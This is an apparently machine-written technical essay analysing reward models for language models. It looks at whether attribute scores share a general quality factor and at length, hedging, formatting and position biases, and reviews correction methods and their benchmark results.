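Whether two qualities conflict also depends on the prompt. For the chemistry student, a third answer could explain the reaction and also warn about the gas. With 0.7 for corrected helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, it would score 0.74, higher than either of the other answers, so training could improve both qualities at once. For the user who wants to fill a room with gas, no answer can be both safe and helpful in the way the user intends. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) traces the conflict between objectives to such limits in the prompts. Its method finds prompts that allow a high score on only one quality and rewrites them to call for several, which raised the overall reward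 by 4.6% on average.

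## Whether separate scores reduce to one general quality factor

On ordinary questions, an answer that scores well on one attribute usually scores well on most of the others. Prompts that make helpfulness and safety conflict, such as a question about how to fill a room with gas, are unusual. If the scores are correlated strongly enough, the heads of a multi-attribute reward model all measure nearly the same thing, and their separate names are misleading. A single dimension that explains most of the variation in a set of scores is called a general factor. The idea comes from intelligence research, where people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

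### How to test for a general factor

The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA). The researcher rescales every attribute to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that K attributes have a total variance of K. PCA then finds the weighted sum of the attributes that varies most from answer to answer, among all sums whose squared weights add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance divided by K is the share of the total variance that one dimension can explain. Each later component is the sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

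Suppose that five attributes all correlate with each other at 0.6. By symmetry, each gets the same weight, 1/√5. The plain sum of the five has a variance of 5 + 20 × 0.6 = 17, because there are five variances of 1 and 20 covariances of 0.6. The weights divide this by 5, which leaves 3.4. The first component's share is therefore

(1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 68%

and the other four components have 8% each. If the attributes were unrelated, every component would have 20%.

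No particular share of the variance proves that there is a general factor. A common rule keeps every component with a variance above 1, meaning that it explains more than a single attribute would. In the example, only the first component passes. *Beyond Unidimensionality* (2026) retains four components from performance evaluations with 28 attributes, although the first explains 40.6% of the variance. *WebNovelBench* (2025) reports that the first component of eight ratings of narrative quality explains more than 75% of the variance, but still calls the eight dimensions complementary.

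The first component's share of the variance can also be high without a general factor, simply because two attributes duplicate each other. If two of five attributes are identical and the other three are unrelated to them and to each other, the first component accounts for 40% of the variance, twice as much as with five unrelated attributes.

Even a real shared dimension may leave out the quality that matters most. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) reports the pairwise correlations between four ratings of 11,892 answers from six language models. Practicality correlates with safety at 0.63 and with completeness at 0.57, but correctness correlates with the other three at only 0.10 to 0.17. PCA on these correlations gives a first component that explains 51% of the variance. This component correlates with practicality at 0.90 but with correctness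 at only 0.29, so calling it overall quality would be a mistake.

### How strongly ratings and scores correlate

In the HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 datasets, people rated answers on helpfulness and four other attributes, and both datasets report how the other four correlate with helpfulness. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) reports the same correlations for ArmoRM's scores. Tsoi and Dönmez had a small language model write one answer to each of 400 prompts and scored the answers with ArmoRM.

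| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer ratings | HelpSteer2 ratings | ArmoRM scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.16 |

For two attributes with correlation r, the first principal component explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so the first component explains 97% and a second dimension would add almost nothing. For helpfulness and verbosity, the first component explains 53%, barely more than the 50% for unrelated attributes.

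The largest principal component of the five HelpSteer2 attributes explains at least about 39% of their total variance. Helpfulness and correctness alone have a component with a variance of 1.94, out of a total of 5 when all five attributes are standardized, and adding the other three can't reduce the largest component's variance. But this minimum comes entirely from helpfulness and correctness, whose scores are nearly duplicates, partly because the guidelines define helpfulness as overall quality.

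ArmoRM's scores for the UltraFeedback attributes also correlate with its helpfulness score, at 0.85 for honesty, 0.88 for instruction-following and 0.81 for truthfulness. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) averages all four UltraFeedback ratings into a single helpfulness score and keeps only verbosity separate.

### Four explanations for high correlations

High correlations have at least four possible causes, and several may operate at once.

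| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Good answers are good in many ways | The correlation persists when different people rate each attribute, for answers by one model to one prompt |
| Raters let an overall impression colour each rating | The correlation falls when different people rate each attribute |
| The heads share one hidden state | The heads' scores correlate more than the ratings of the same answers |
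| The answers differ mostly in overall competence | The correlation falls when one model writes all the answers |

Only the first of these explanations would make the general factor a property of the answers. The factor would come from the raters if the halo effect explains it, from the network if a shared hidden state does, and from the dataset's construction if differences in competence do.

### Differences in competence

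If a dataset mixes answers from strong and weak language models, the strong models' answers will tend to be more correct, coherent and helpful. These attributes would then correlate across the dataset even if they were unrelated among the answers of any one model. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) reports that UltraFeedback's answers come from 17 models, so its scores could correlate for this reason.

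A single model with 43 billion parameters wrote all the answers in HelpSteer, so differences in competence between models can't be the main reason its scores agree. Tsoi and Dönmez compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted how often two attributes favoured different answers, leaving out ties. In HelpSteer, helpfulness disagreed with correctness in 2.7% of the pairs and with coherence in 6.7%. In UltraFeedback, whose answers came from the most varied set of models, helpfulness disagreed with each of the other three attributes in 16% to 19% of the pairs. The datasets also differ in their attributes and raters, so the comparison doesn't show that competence is unimportant in UltraFeedback.

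The change from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2 is just as hard to explain by competence. HelpSteer2's answers come from models of 8 to 340 billion parameters and a few human writers. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness rose, as the competence explanation predicts, but all the others fell. Wang and colleagues, who made HelpSteer2, attribute the fall for coherence to stronger models. The average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, so coherence varied too little to predict much.

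Verbosity and complexity also track helpfulness more closely in these within-prompt comparisons. The more verbose HelpSteer answer was the more helpful one in 77% of the pairs, and the more complex answer was the more helpful one in 80%. Yet across the whole dataset, both attributes correlate with helpfulness at only about 0.25. Different prompts call for different amounts of detail, which weakens the correlation across prompts, and the pairwise figures leave out ties, so they cover only the clearer cases. A reward model mainly compares answers to the same prompt, where verbosity is much less independent of helpfulness than the table of correlations suggests. Similarly, ArmoRM's correlations partly reflect which prompts were easy, because they come from one answer per prompt.

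### The halo effect

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the halo effect to work by the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. A rater who likes something overall also rates its separate attributes higher, even with enough evidence to judge each one independently. The paper tests language models by asking them to rate one attribute of an asset, then asking again after adding a good or bad fact about an unrelated attribute. A change in the rating with the added fact indicates a halo effect. Researchers could run the same test on preference data by inserting a false date into an otherwise unchanged answer and checking whether its coherence rating falls.

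HelpSteer2's figures suggest that errors in rating one attribute affect the ratings of another. Two people's ratings of an answer agree at 0.79 on both helpfulness and correctness. If this measure of agreement behaves like an ordinary correlation, the average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.92. If the errors in the two attributes were independent, average helpfulness and average correctness could then correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if the attributes were identical. The reported correlation is 0.94, so the errors are probably related. A rater who wrongly thinks an answer is accurate will also overrate its helpfulness. This isn't necessarily a bias, because the definition of helpfulness includes accuracy.

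In UltraFeedback's template, from Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 rates four answers at a time on only one attribute, which reduces the risk of a halo effect. The dataset's higher rate of disagreement between attributes is consistent with this benefit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has AI judges assess one criterion at a time for this reason.

It isn't clear whether AI raters are more prone to a halo effect than people. In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), truthfulness ratings correlated with accuracy ratings at 0.92 for AI raters and 0.71 for human raters, but for comprehensibility the correlation was 0.20 for AI raters and 0.32 for people. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), which studied ratings of feedback to students, several of the human ratings correlated positively, while most pairs of AI ratings had correlations near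 zero. A higher correlation also doesn't prove a halo effect, since accuracy and truthfulness really are related. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses a better method for essay scoring. It fits a statistical model to the ratings and looks for a halo effect in what the model leaves unexplained, with trained human raters as the baseline.

### A shared hidden state

All the heads in ArmoRM take the same vector as input, which could make their scores more alike than the ratings they were trained on. Suppose each of two ratings is the sum of a shared part with a variance of 0.6 and an independent part with a variance of 0.4. The ratings then correlate at 0.6. If the frozen network encodes only the shared part, each head can at best predict that part, and the two heads' scores will then correlate at 1.

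Something like this may have happened with coherence. It correlates with helpfulness at 0.63 in HelpSteer's ratings but at 0.91 in ArmoRM's scores. Raters also agree less about coherence than about helpfulness, and a head can learn only the predictable part of their ratings, which may be mostly general quality. The two correlations aren't directly comparable, because the ratings and the scores are for different answers. Collecting new human ratings for the 400 answers that ArmoRM scored would fix this.

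But a shared hidden state doesn't force the scores to correlate. It has 4,096 entries, enough for many unrelated directions, and ArmoRM's complexity and verbosity scores correlate with its helpfulness scores even less than the corresponding ratings do. If the scores for different attributes are nearly identical, it's probably because the network doesn't encode the difference between the attributes or because the ratings don't distinguish them.

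Surface flaws can also lower several scores at once. Tsoi and Dönmez used DPO-style training to improve two attributes together. For helpfulness and correctness from HelpSteer, both ArmoRM scores rose in every setting. For the UltraFeedback attributes, whose scores correlate with helpfulness at 0.81 to 0.88, no setting improved both. The trained models' answers averaged up to about 970 words, and over 95% of some models' answers repeated a four-token sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition, the scores for both attributes rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Such scores may therefore correlate partly because rambling lowers all of them.

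### Directions inside the network

Nadaf looked for the same pattern in the hidden states. The library computes one direction each for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity from chosen and rejected answers, using the same averaging method as for the concept directions. The cosines between pairs of these directions ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM.

The method builds in some of this similarity. Each direction points from rejected answers to chosen ones, so anything that chosen answers have in common enters all four. Suppose each direction consists of a common part of length a and a part of its own of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The cosine between any two directions is then

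a² / (a² + 1)

This is 0.5 when the common part is as long as the specific part, and 0.92 when it is about 3.4 times as long. The common part could be general quality, but it could also be greater answer length, a more recent chatbot's style or anything else that distinguishes chosen answers in the benchmark.

The reward direction w probably explains only a little of the overlap, because Nadaf's concept directions had cosines of at most 0.34 with w. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.3 with w and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.09. Isolating the qualities would require pairs that differ in only one quality, such as a correct answer and a copy with one false statement. For ArmoRM, a researcher can also use the library to compare the directions of the attribute heads, which requires no preference pairs.

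Even head directions would not settle whether the scores share a factor, because the correlation between two scores also depends on how the hidden states vary. Suppose accuracy and detail are separate entries of the hidden state and correlate at 0.6 across a set of answers. If two heads each read one entry, the cosine between their directions is 0, but their scores still correlate at 0.6. A low cosine therefore shows that the network could tell two qualities apart, even if their scores correlate on a given set of answers.

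Nadaf also listed the ten network blocks that contribute most to the score for each quality and compared the lists. Any two lists had at least nine blocks in common in Skywork (Jaccard similarity of 0.82 to 1.00) and six to eight in ArmoRM (0.43 to 0.67). Nadaf concludes that Skywork, the single-score model, uses the same circuitry for every quality, whereas ArmoRM, the multi-attribute model, has some circuitry specific to each.

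I don't think this comparison is much evidence for or against a general factor. The lists rank blocks by their contribution along the same direction for all four qualities, and the last few blocks contribute heavily along it whatever the answers are about. ArmoRM's score gaps along its averaged direction are also tiny, which makes its rankings noisier, so its lists would overlap less even if it processed every quality in the same way. Patching the blocks and measuring each attribute head separately would be a fairer test.

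### A theorem that assumes the correlation

Zhang and colleagues, who trained SMORM's preference head and attribute heads together, offer a theoretical reason to expect a link. Write r_s for the preference head's score and r_m for the average of the K attribute scores. Their theorem states that, for every prompt and answer,

r_m ≥ c · r_s − ε

for some constants c and ε that are not negative. They infer that an answer with a high preference score is guaranteed a respectable average on the attributes, which would explain why the preference head alone works about as well as all the heads together.

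The formula for c shows where the link comes from. Let g_i be the average amount by which attribute head i scores chosen answers above rejected ones. Then c is the average of the g_i, divided by a positive number that measures how well the preference head separates the pairs. The theorem assumes that the sum of the g_i is zero or positive, which in effect assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, already favour the answers people prefer. If the sum is zero, c is zero, and the inequality gives only a fixed minimum that doesn't depend on the preference score.

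Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that chosen answers normally have higher total ratings than rejected ones. That is reasonable for most datasets, but it is an observation about the data, so the theorem isn't independent evidence that preference and the attributes share a factor.

The constant ε weakens the result further. The theorem also assumes that hidden states have a limited size, so both scores have limited ranges, and the inequality holds for any two such scores if ε is large enough. It is therefore informative only when ε is small. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, an answer with a preference score of 3 is guaranteed an attribute average of at least 0.5, and an answer with a preference score of 1 is guaranteed at least −0.5. The second answer could still have the higher average. The bound also applies only to the average, so a high correctness score could offset a low coherence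 score.

### Qualities outside the factor

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo choose the better of two answers on each of about a dozen principles, including factuality, empathy and conciseness, and told it to ignore the answers' other qualities. Some principles correlated fairly strongly, but sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts, correlated only weakly with the rest. This suggests that a single general factor would miss part of what makes an answer good.

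Williams then trained a separate preference model for each principle and fitted weights to predict human preferences from the models' scores. Only sycophancy had a negative weight, which Williams interprets as a sign that people preferred the more sycophantic answers. But each weight describes the effect of one score with the others held constant, so when scores are correlated, a weight can be negative even if people don't favour sycophancy overall.

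However, another of Williams's results suggests that most of the scores rise and fall together. The average, the median and the lowest of the scores predicted human preferences about equally well, and chatbots trained with the different combinations were about equally good. One would expect this if most of the scores moved together, because the method of combining them would then make little difference.

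A general quality factor also covers some other qualities poorly. *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that in the older Open Assistant dataset, creativity and humour correlate with overall quality either negatively or at less than 0.35. A factor that summarises quality for an average reader also can't capture what only some readers want. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) scored answers with a reward model that has the five HelpSteer2 attributes, and none of the scores correlated much with which answer people chose as better suited to a particular user.

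Helpfulness and harmlessness seem the most obvious candidates for separate factors. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 19 reward models and AI judges on both in *RMB*. Among the top ten, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57. The researchers conclude that a model can hardly judge both well.

That correlation is across models, not across answers. Two attributes can receive similar scores on nearly every answer even if the models that judge one best are mediocre at judging the other. Conversely, a larger base model might improve judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness even if helpful answers were usually harmful.

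The negative correlation also seems to depend on which models are included. When the published table's two accuracy measures are averaged for each quality, helpfulness and harmlessness have a rank correlation of about +0.67 across all 19 models. The weakest models are weak at both. Selecting only models with high overall scores lowers the correlation, because a model with modest helpfulness accuracy can reach the top ten only by being very good on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues' result is consistent with a trade-off among strong models, but the full table fits at least as well with a general ability to judge answers.

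The better evidence against a single factor comes from sensitive prompts. Tanwar and Atanasova trained two kinds of specialised model, and on these prompts one kind nearly always preferred answering while the other nearly always preferred refusing, so no single ordering of the answers could match both. The first component of a large, ordinary dataset would not show this conflict if few of its prompts were sensitive.

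### Extracting several preference directions

Researchers can also use PCA to look for structure in preference data without attribute labels. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the rejected answer's hidden state from the chosen one's for about 550,000 preference pairs. They then applied PCA to the differences and used each resulting direction as a reward head.

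The first direction was the best overall. On a reward model built from Gemma 2B, it reached 73.5% on RewardBench, compared with 73.3% for a head trained on the same pairs. Other directions were much better at particular qualities. The tenth direction ranked the more user-friendly answer higher 79.8% of the time, while the trained head did so 50.6% of the time, about chance. The tenth direction also reached 96.4% on humour, compared with 69.0% for the trained head.

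Finding many directions is not alone evidence of many values. PCA always returns as many directions as the hidden state has entries, all of them orthogonal, whether or not people's values are. Luo and colleagues also used the test data to pick the best of 100 directions for each quality, and for some qualities that data had only about 80 examples. With so few examples, the best of 100 directions that each performed at chance could reach roughly 64% accuracy by luck, though not 96%.

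A second experiment avoids this selection. For each quality, Luo and colleagues used five labelled pairs to set weights for 100 directions, then tested the weighted sum on the remaining pairs. The table gives average accuracy over five qualities, including humour, creativity and scientific rigour. The third network is a chatbot without reward training.

| Heads | Gemma 2B reward model | Llama 3 8B reward model | Gemma 2 9B chatbot |
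|---|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 71.4 | 84.4 | 74.6 |
| 100 random directions | 84.8 | 82.3 | 63.0 |
| First 100 PCA directions | 90.0 | 93.1 | 79.6 |

On the Gemma reward model, random directions produce most of the improvement over the trained head, which means much of the benefit there comes from the five labelled pairs. Drawing the random directions a second way raised the Llama figure to 87.5. The PCA directions still did better in every case, by 5 to 17 points.

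The theory behind the method is weaker than the results. Luo and colleagues argue that the best reward direction is approximately a principal component. For small scores, the average log-probability that a head w gives to the labels is about

−log 2 + ½ w · μ − ⅛ wᵀΣw

where μ is the average difference between chosen and rejected hidden states and Σ describes how the differences vary. The derivation sets μ to zero, which removes the preference signal. It also leaves open the sign of the last term, which is negative, so what remains favours the direction with the least variance rather than the most. The first direction probably does well on the two reward models because preference training has already spread their hidden states out along the reward direction.

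Reward training encourages one dominant direction in the hidden states that tracks overall preference, and the score depends mainly on that direction. Humour and user-friendliness can still be decoded from the same hidden states, but the trained head gives them little weight. This would reconcile the evidence for a general factor with the evidence against one.

The number of additional dimensions may be small. Luo and colleagues compared the weights of the 100 directions across different qualities. The weights for storytelling correlated with those for humour and for creativity at about 0.87, while those for scientific rigour correlated with storytelling at −0.35 and with general chat at −0.46. Storytelling, humour and creativity may therefore reflect a single dimension of expressive writing, much as helpfulness and correctness reflect a single dimension in HelpSteer2.

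## Length, formatting, hedging and position inside the model

Some of what looks like general quality in preference data may be length. Length became the standard example of a shortcut after *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced its effect through each stage of RLHF. In the paper's three preference datasets, the chosen answer was the longer one in 55.7% to 63.1% of pairs. The reward models trained on these pairs gave longer answers higher scores much more consistently. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the score correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72.

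The correlation can be high even if the score rises slowly with length. A model that had learned only a faint preference for longer answers would have a correlation of 1. The models seem to have learned something like this, because they stayed unsure about most pairs. When they became confident, rightly or wrongly, they mostly favoured the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues then trained chatbots against these reward models. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped the answers by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. They also trained chatbots with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length.

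| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

AI judges, which may favour longer answers, compared each trained chatbot with the untrained one to produce the win rates. But length alone doesn't explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the untrained chatbot won only 48% of the time, although these answers were longer than those of the chatbot trained for length. Training towards a target length must have changed the content too.

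When the data was balanced so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between score and length on RLCD fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that the reward model had learned little besides length.

### Newer models that penalise padding

Developers have since curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model built on DeBERTa and four recent ones, including the RewardBench 2 leader, here called Skywork-Llama-8B. They took many school maths questions and had a language model write three solutions to each: a wrong one, a right one, and a padded version of the right one. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words, the right ones 171, and the padded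 ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right solution above the wrong one, before and after a correction explained below.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Padded, before | Concise, after | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
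| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they are about equally long, but it usually scores the correct solution higher when that solution is padded. Padding has the opposite effect on the newer models. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the shorter, incorrect solution above the padded, correct one 44% of the time.

On RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores still rise with length, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 (DeBERTa's is 0.61), so they don't penalise long answers in general. Many people would also prefer a concise solution to one padded to nearly three times its length, but it is a mistake to score the padded solution below a wrong one.

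Reward models trained on common public data can favour elaborate answers. The RM-Bench benchmark presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. In its Easy pairs the right answer is more elaborate, in its Normal pairs the styles match, and in its Hard pairs the wrong answer is more elaborate. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 80,000 Skywork pairs. The model scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, where guessing would give 50%.

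### Hedging, stated confidence and position

Fein and colleagues tested hedging on multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They compared the plain statement "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Ideally, a reward model would score a direct correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged incorrect answer, and a direct incorrect answer lowest.

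None of the five models did this reliably. Adding the hedge to the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Hedging a wrong answer usually lowered its score too. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version only 0.7% of the time. The one clear exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on one of the other datasets.

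These results conflict with Nadaf's finding that moving the hidden state towards hedging raised the score in an earlier Skywork model. The two studies used different Skywork models, but Fein and colleagues' test is better because their texts differ only in the hedge. The conflict adds to the suspicion that Nadaf's six directions shared something unrelated to their labels.

To test the effect of stated confidence, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each right answer and noted which version scored highest. They then correlated the confidence level in the top-scoring version with whether the reward model had originally picked the right answer. The best model, Skywork-Llama-8B, had a rank correlation of only 0.35, and DeBERTa's was zero.

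The order of the options also affected accuracy, mostly in maths. When Fein and colleagues moved the right option between A, B, C and D, accuracy on maths questions had a standard deviation across positions of 27.7 points for DeBERTa and 7.6 to 17.2 points for the newer models. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the standard deviation for the newer models was at most 5.3 points. A chatbot can't control where a user puts the right option, so it can exploit this bias less than a bias about length or tone.

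### Subtracting a direction

Fein and colleagues correct these biases without retraining the model. For length, they first compute a direction p in the same way as Nadaf's concept directions, from the average difference between the last hidden states of padded and concise versions of the same right answers. They then subtract from each new hidden state h the part that lies along p, before the reward head reads it:

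h′ = h − α (p · h) p

α sets how much of the direction is removed, and α = 1 removes it completely. For hedging, p is computed from answers with and without the hedge.

Substituting h′ into the reward formula gives

r′ = (w − α (w · p) p) · h + b

Subtracting the direction is therefore the same as changing the reward head, and leaves everything the network computes before it untouched.

Suppose a hidden state has one entry for accuracy and one for length, with w = (2, 1) and b = 0. If the long and short answers are equally accurate on average, they differ on average only in length, so p = (0, 1) and the new head is (2, 0). If the long answers are also more accurate, with averages of (0.9, 1.3) for the long ones and (0.3, 0.5) for the short ones, then p = (0.6, 0.8) and the new head is (0.8, −0.6).

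| Answer | Hidden state | Original score | Score without (0, 1) | Score without (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Long and right | (1, 3) | 5 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Short and wrong | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long and wrong | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | −1.8 |

The original head scores a long wrong answer above a short right one. Removing the pure length direction fixes this, but removing the mixed direction makes the head penalise length, so a long right answer scores below a short wrong one. Fein and colleagues guard against this penalty in the maths test by padding correct answers.

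*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the reward head itself in much the same way. The method trains detectors for attributes such as length and confidence, finds the direction in which hidden states vary with each detector, and limits the strength of each edit so that accuracy on held-out pairs stays within a set margin. For a new dataset, it picks the attributes that most affect the scores, without using preference labels. Across five reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, more than with two methods that involve further training. But the plainer answer is always right in Hard pairs, so a model could also gain by starting to penalise elaborate answers. Results on the Easy pairs would show whether that happened.

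### What the correction changes

On padded maths solutions, Fein and colleagues' correction removed most of the gap in four of the five models but little of it in Skywork-Llama-8B. Their correction for hedging worked in all five, reducing the average accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged from 22.6 points to about zero. The corrected models also mostly favoured the direct version when they had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and the hedged version when they hadn't. Fein and colleagues conclude that the preference now follows the model's own uncertainty. A more mundane explanation is that hedging dilutes an answer's content, which lowers high scores and raises low ones.

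For stated confidence, full removal raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13 and AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.27 to 0.10. In the two Llama-based models, the directions evidently carried useful information about when confidence was justified. Removing half of each direction avoided the loss, so a developer would have to tune α separately for each model. For position, DeBERTa's spread across options on maths questions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork-Llama-8B's barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7.

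Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction. Fein and colleagues' statistical test rules out only losses of more than 5 points, about the whole spread among the five leading models. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores of chosen and rejected answers are. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the position directions shrank this gap from an average of 10.7 to 6.9, while accuracy hardly changed. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models with identical rankings but differently scaled scores train different chatbots.

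In best-of-n sampling, the benefit was small except for the oldest model, DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues used each reward model to choose among 64 answers to each maths question. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% because DeBERTa's rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points, and their scores had hardly depended on length in this setting to begin with.

For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues computed a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt. The corrected models' choices beat the original models' choices 51.5% to 54.4% of the time for four models, adjusted for length, but only 46.2% of the time for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Long and short answers can differ in quality as well as length, so this direction may have mixed the two. This kind of correction did not work at all for agreement with the user or sensitivity to particular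 chatbots' styles.

### Neurons that track surface properties

A correction can also act earlier in the network. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, 2026) looked for neurons that track five properties of an answer: length, word overlap with the prompt, and the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers. They ran 500 examples from RewardBench through two reward models, GRM-Gemma2-2B and FsfairX. For each property, they picked the neurons whose activity at the final token had the highest and lowest rank correlations with it. When scoring new answers, they fixed these neurons at their median values, so that differences between answers could no longer affect the score through them.

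The neurons most correlated with each property were mostly in the early layers, except for word overlap in FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the models pick up surface features through shallow processing. But correlation alone can't show which of these neurons affect the score.

The table compares the paper's method with two simpler ones on RM-Bench. The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character, and the length regression fits a curve of score against length and subtracts the fitted value.

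| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| | Neurons fixed | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| | Length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| | Neurons fixed | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| | Length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |

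Fixing the neurons made little difference, and FsfairX did slightly worse on the Hard pairs. This may be because Shinoda and colleagues' tuning selected only 0.085% of FsfairX's neurons, compared with 1.7% of GRM-Gemma2-2B's. The length regression made GRM-Gemma2-2B almost equally accurate on all three kinds of pair, but it reversed FsfairX's bias, giving plain answers the advantage.

Results on RewardBench were just as mixed. Where the better answer was shorter, fixing the neurons improved accuracy by less than 0.1 points in both models. Where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in GRM-Gemma2-2B and 0.7 in FsfairX. The plain length penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% where the better answer was shorter, but lowered it by 1.7 points where the better answer was longer.

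Shinoda and colleagues also used the reward models to label data for training chatbots. With FsfairX, fixing the neurons raised the chatbots' length-adjusted win rates by about 2 points. The chosen answer was still the longer one in 63% of the pairs, so less length bias in the labels can't explain that gain. The length penalty produced higher length-adjusted win rates than fixing the neurons in all four combinations of reward model and chatbot, but it lowered the unadjusted win rates.

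### When using length is a mistake

The phrase "length bias" can mean that a reward model encodes length, that its score uses length, or that using length is wrong.

The newer models clearly encode length. Fein and colleagues trained classifiers to tell padded answers from concise ones using the models' last hidden states, and the AUC was at least 0.996 for all four models. This is not surprising, because the answers differ by about 300 words.

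Reward models differ far more in how much they use length than in how clearly they encode it. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B encode length about equally clearly, but removing the length direction raised accuracy on padded solutions by 19.3 points in AllenAI-Llama-8B and only 2.1 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B still penalised the padded solutions after the removal, so its score probably depends on something else about them, such as repetition.

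Whether it is wrong to favor longer answers depends on what the extra words contribute. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits an answer's quality into the amount of information it contains and its desirability, which covers qualities like correctness and consistency that don't depend on length. The paper used GPT-4 as the judge, so its results may not carry over to reward models. An answer pasted three times lost to the original more often than not, as did an answer filled with loosely related detail. Asking for a thorough answer raised the win rate, and asking for a brief one lowered it. So GPT-4 seems to respond mostly to the information that longer answers tend to contain. But when asked to choose between two answers about whether a tweet was offensive, it still picked a wordy one over the concise one that people preferred.

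Length is a fair sign of quality when the extra text tells the user something they need. The long answer to the bleach question is better partly because it explains the danger and what to do instead. Length becomes a shortcut when the score also rises for text that adds nothing, or when length outweighs correctness.

Debiasing should therefore not aim for zero correlation between score and length. Lamparth and colleagues note that subtracting a fitted length trend assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 on RM-Bench even with the method that reduced it most among those compared. Some of the remaining correlation may be justified, because the detailed versions of RM-Bench's answers can contain more information than the short ones.

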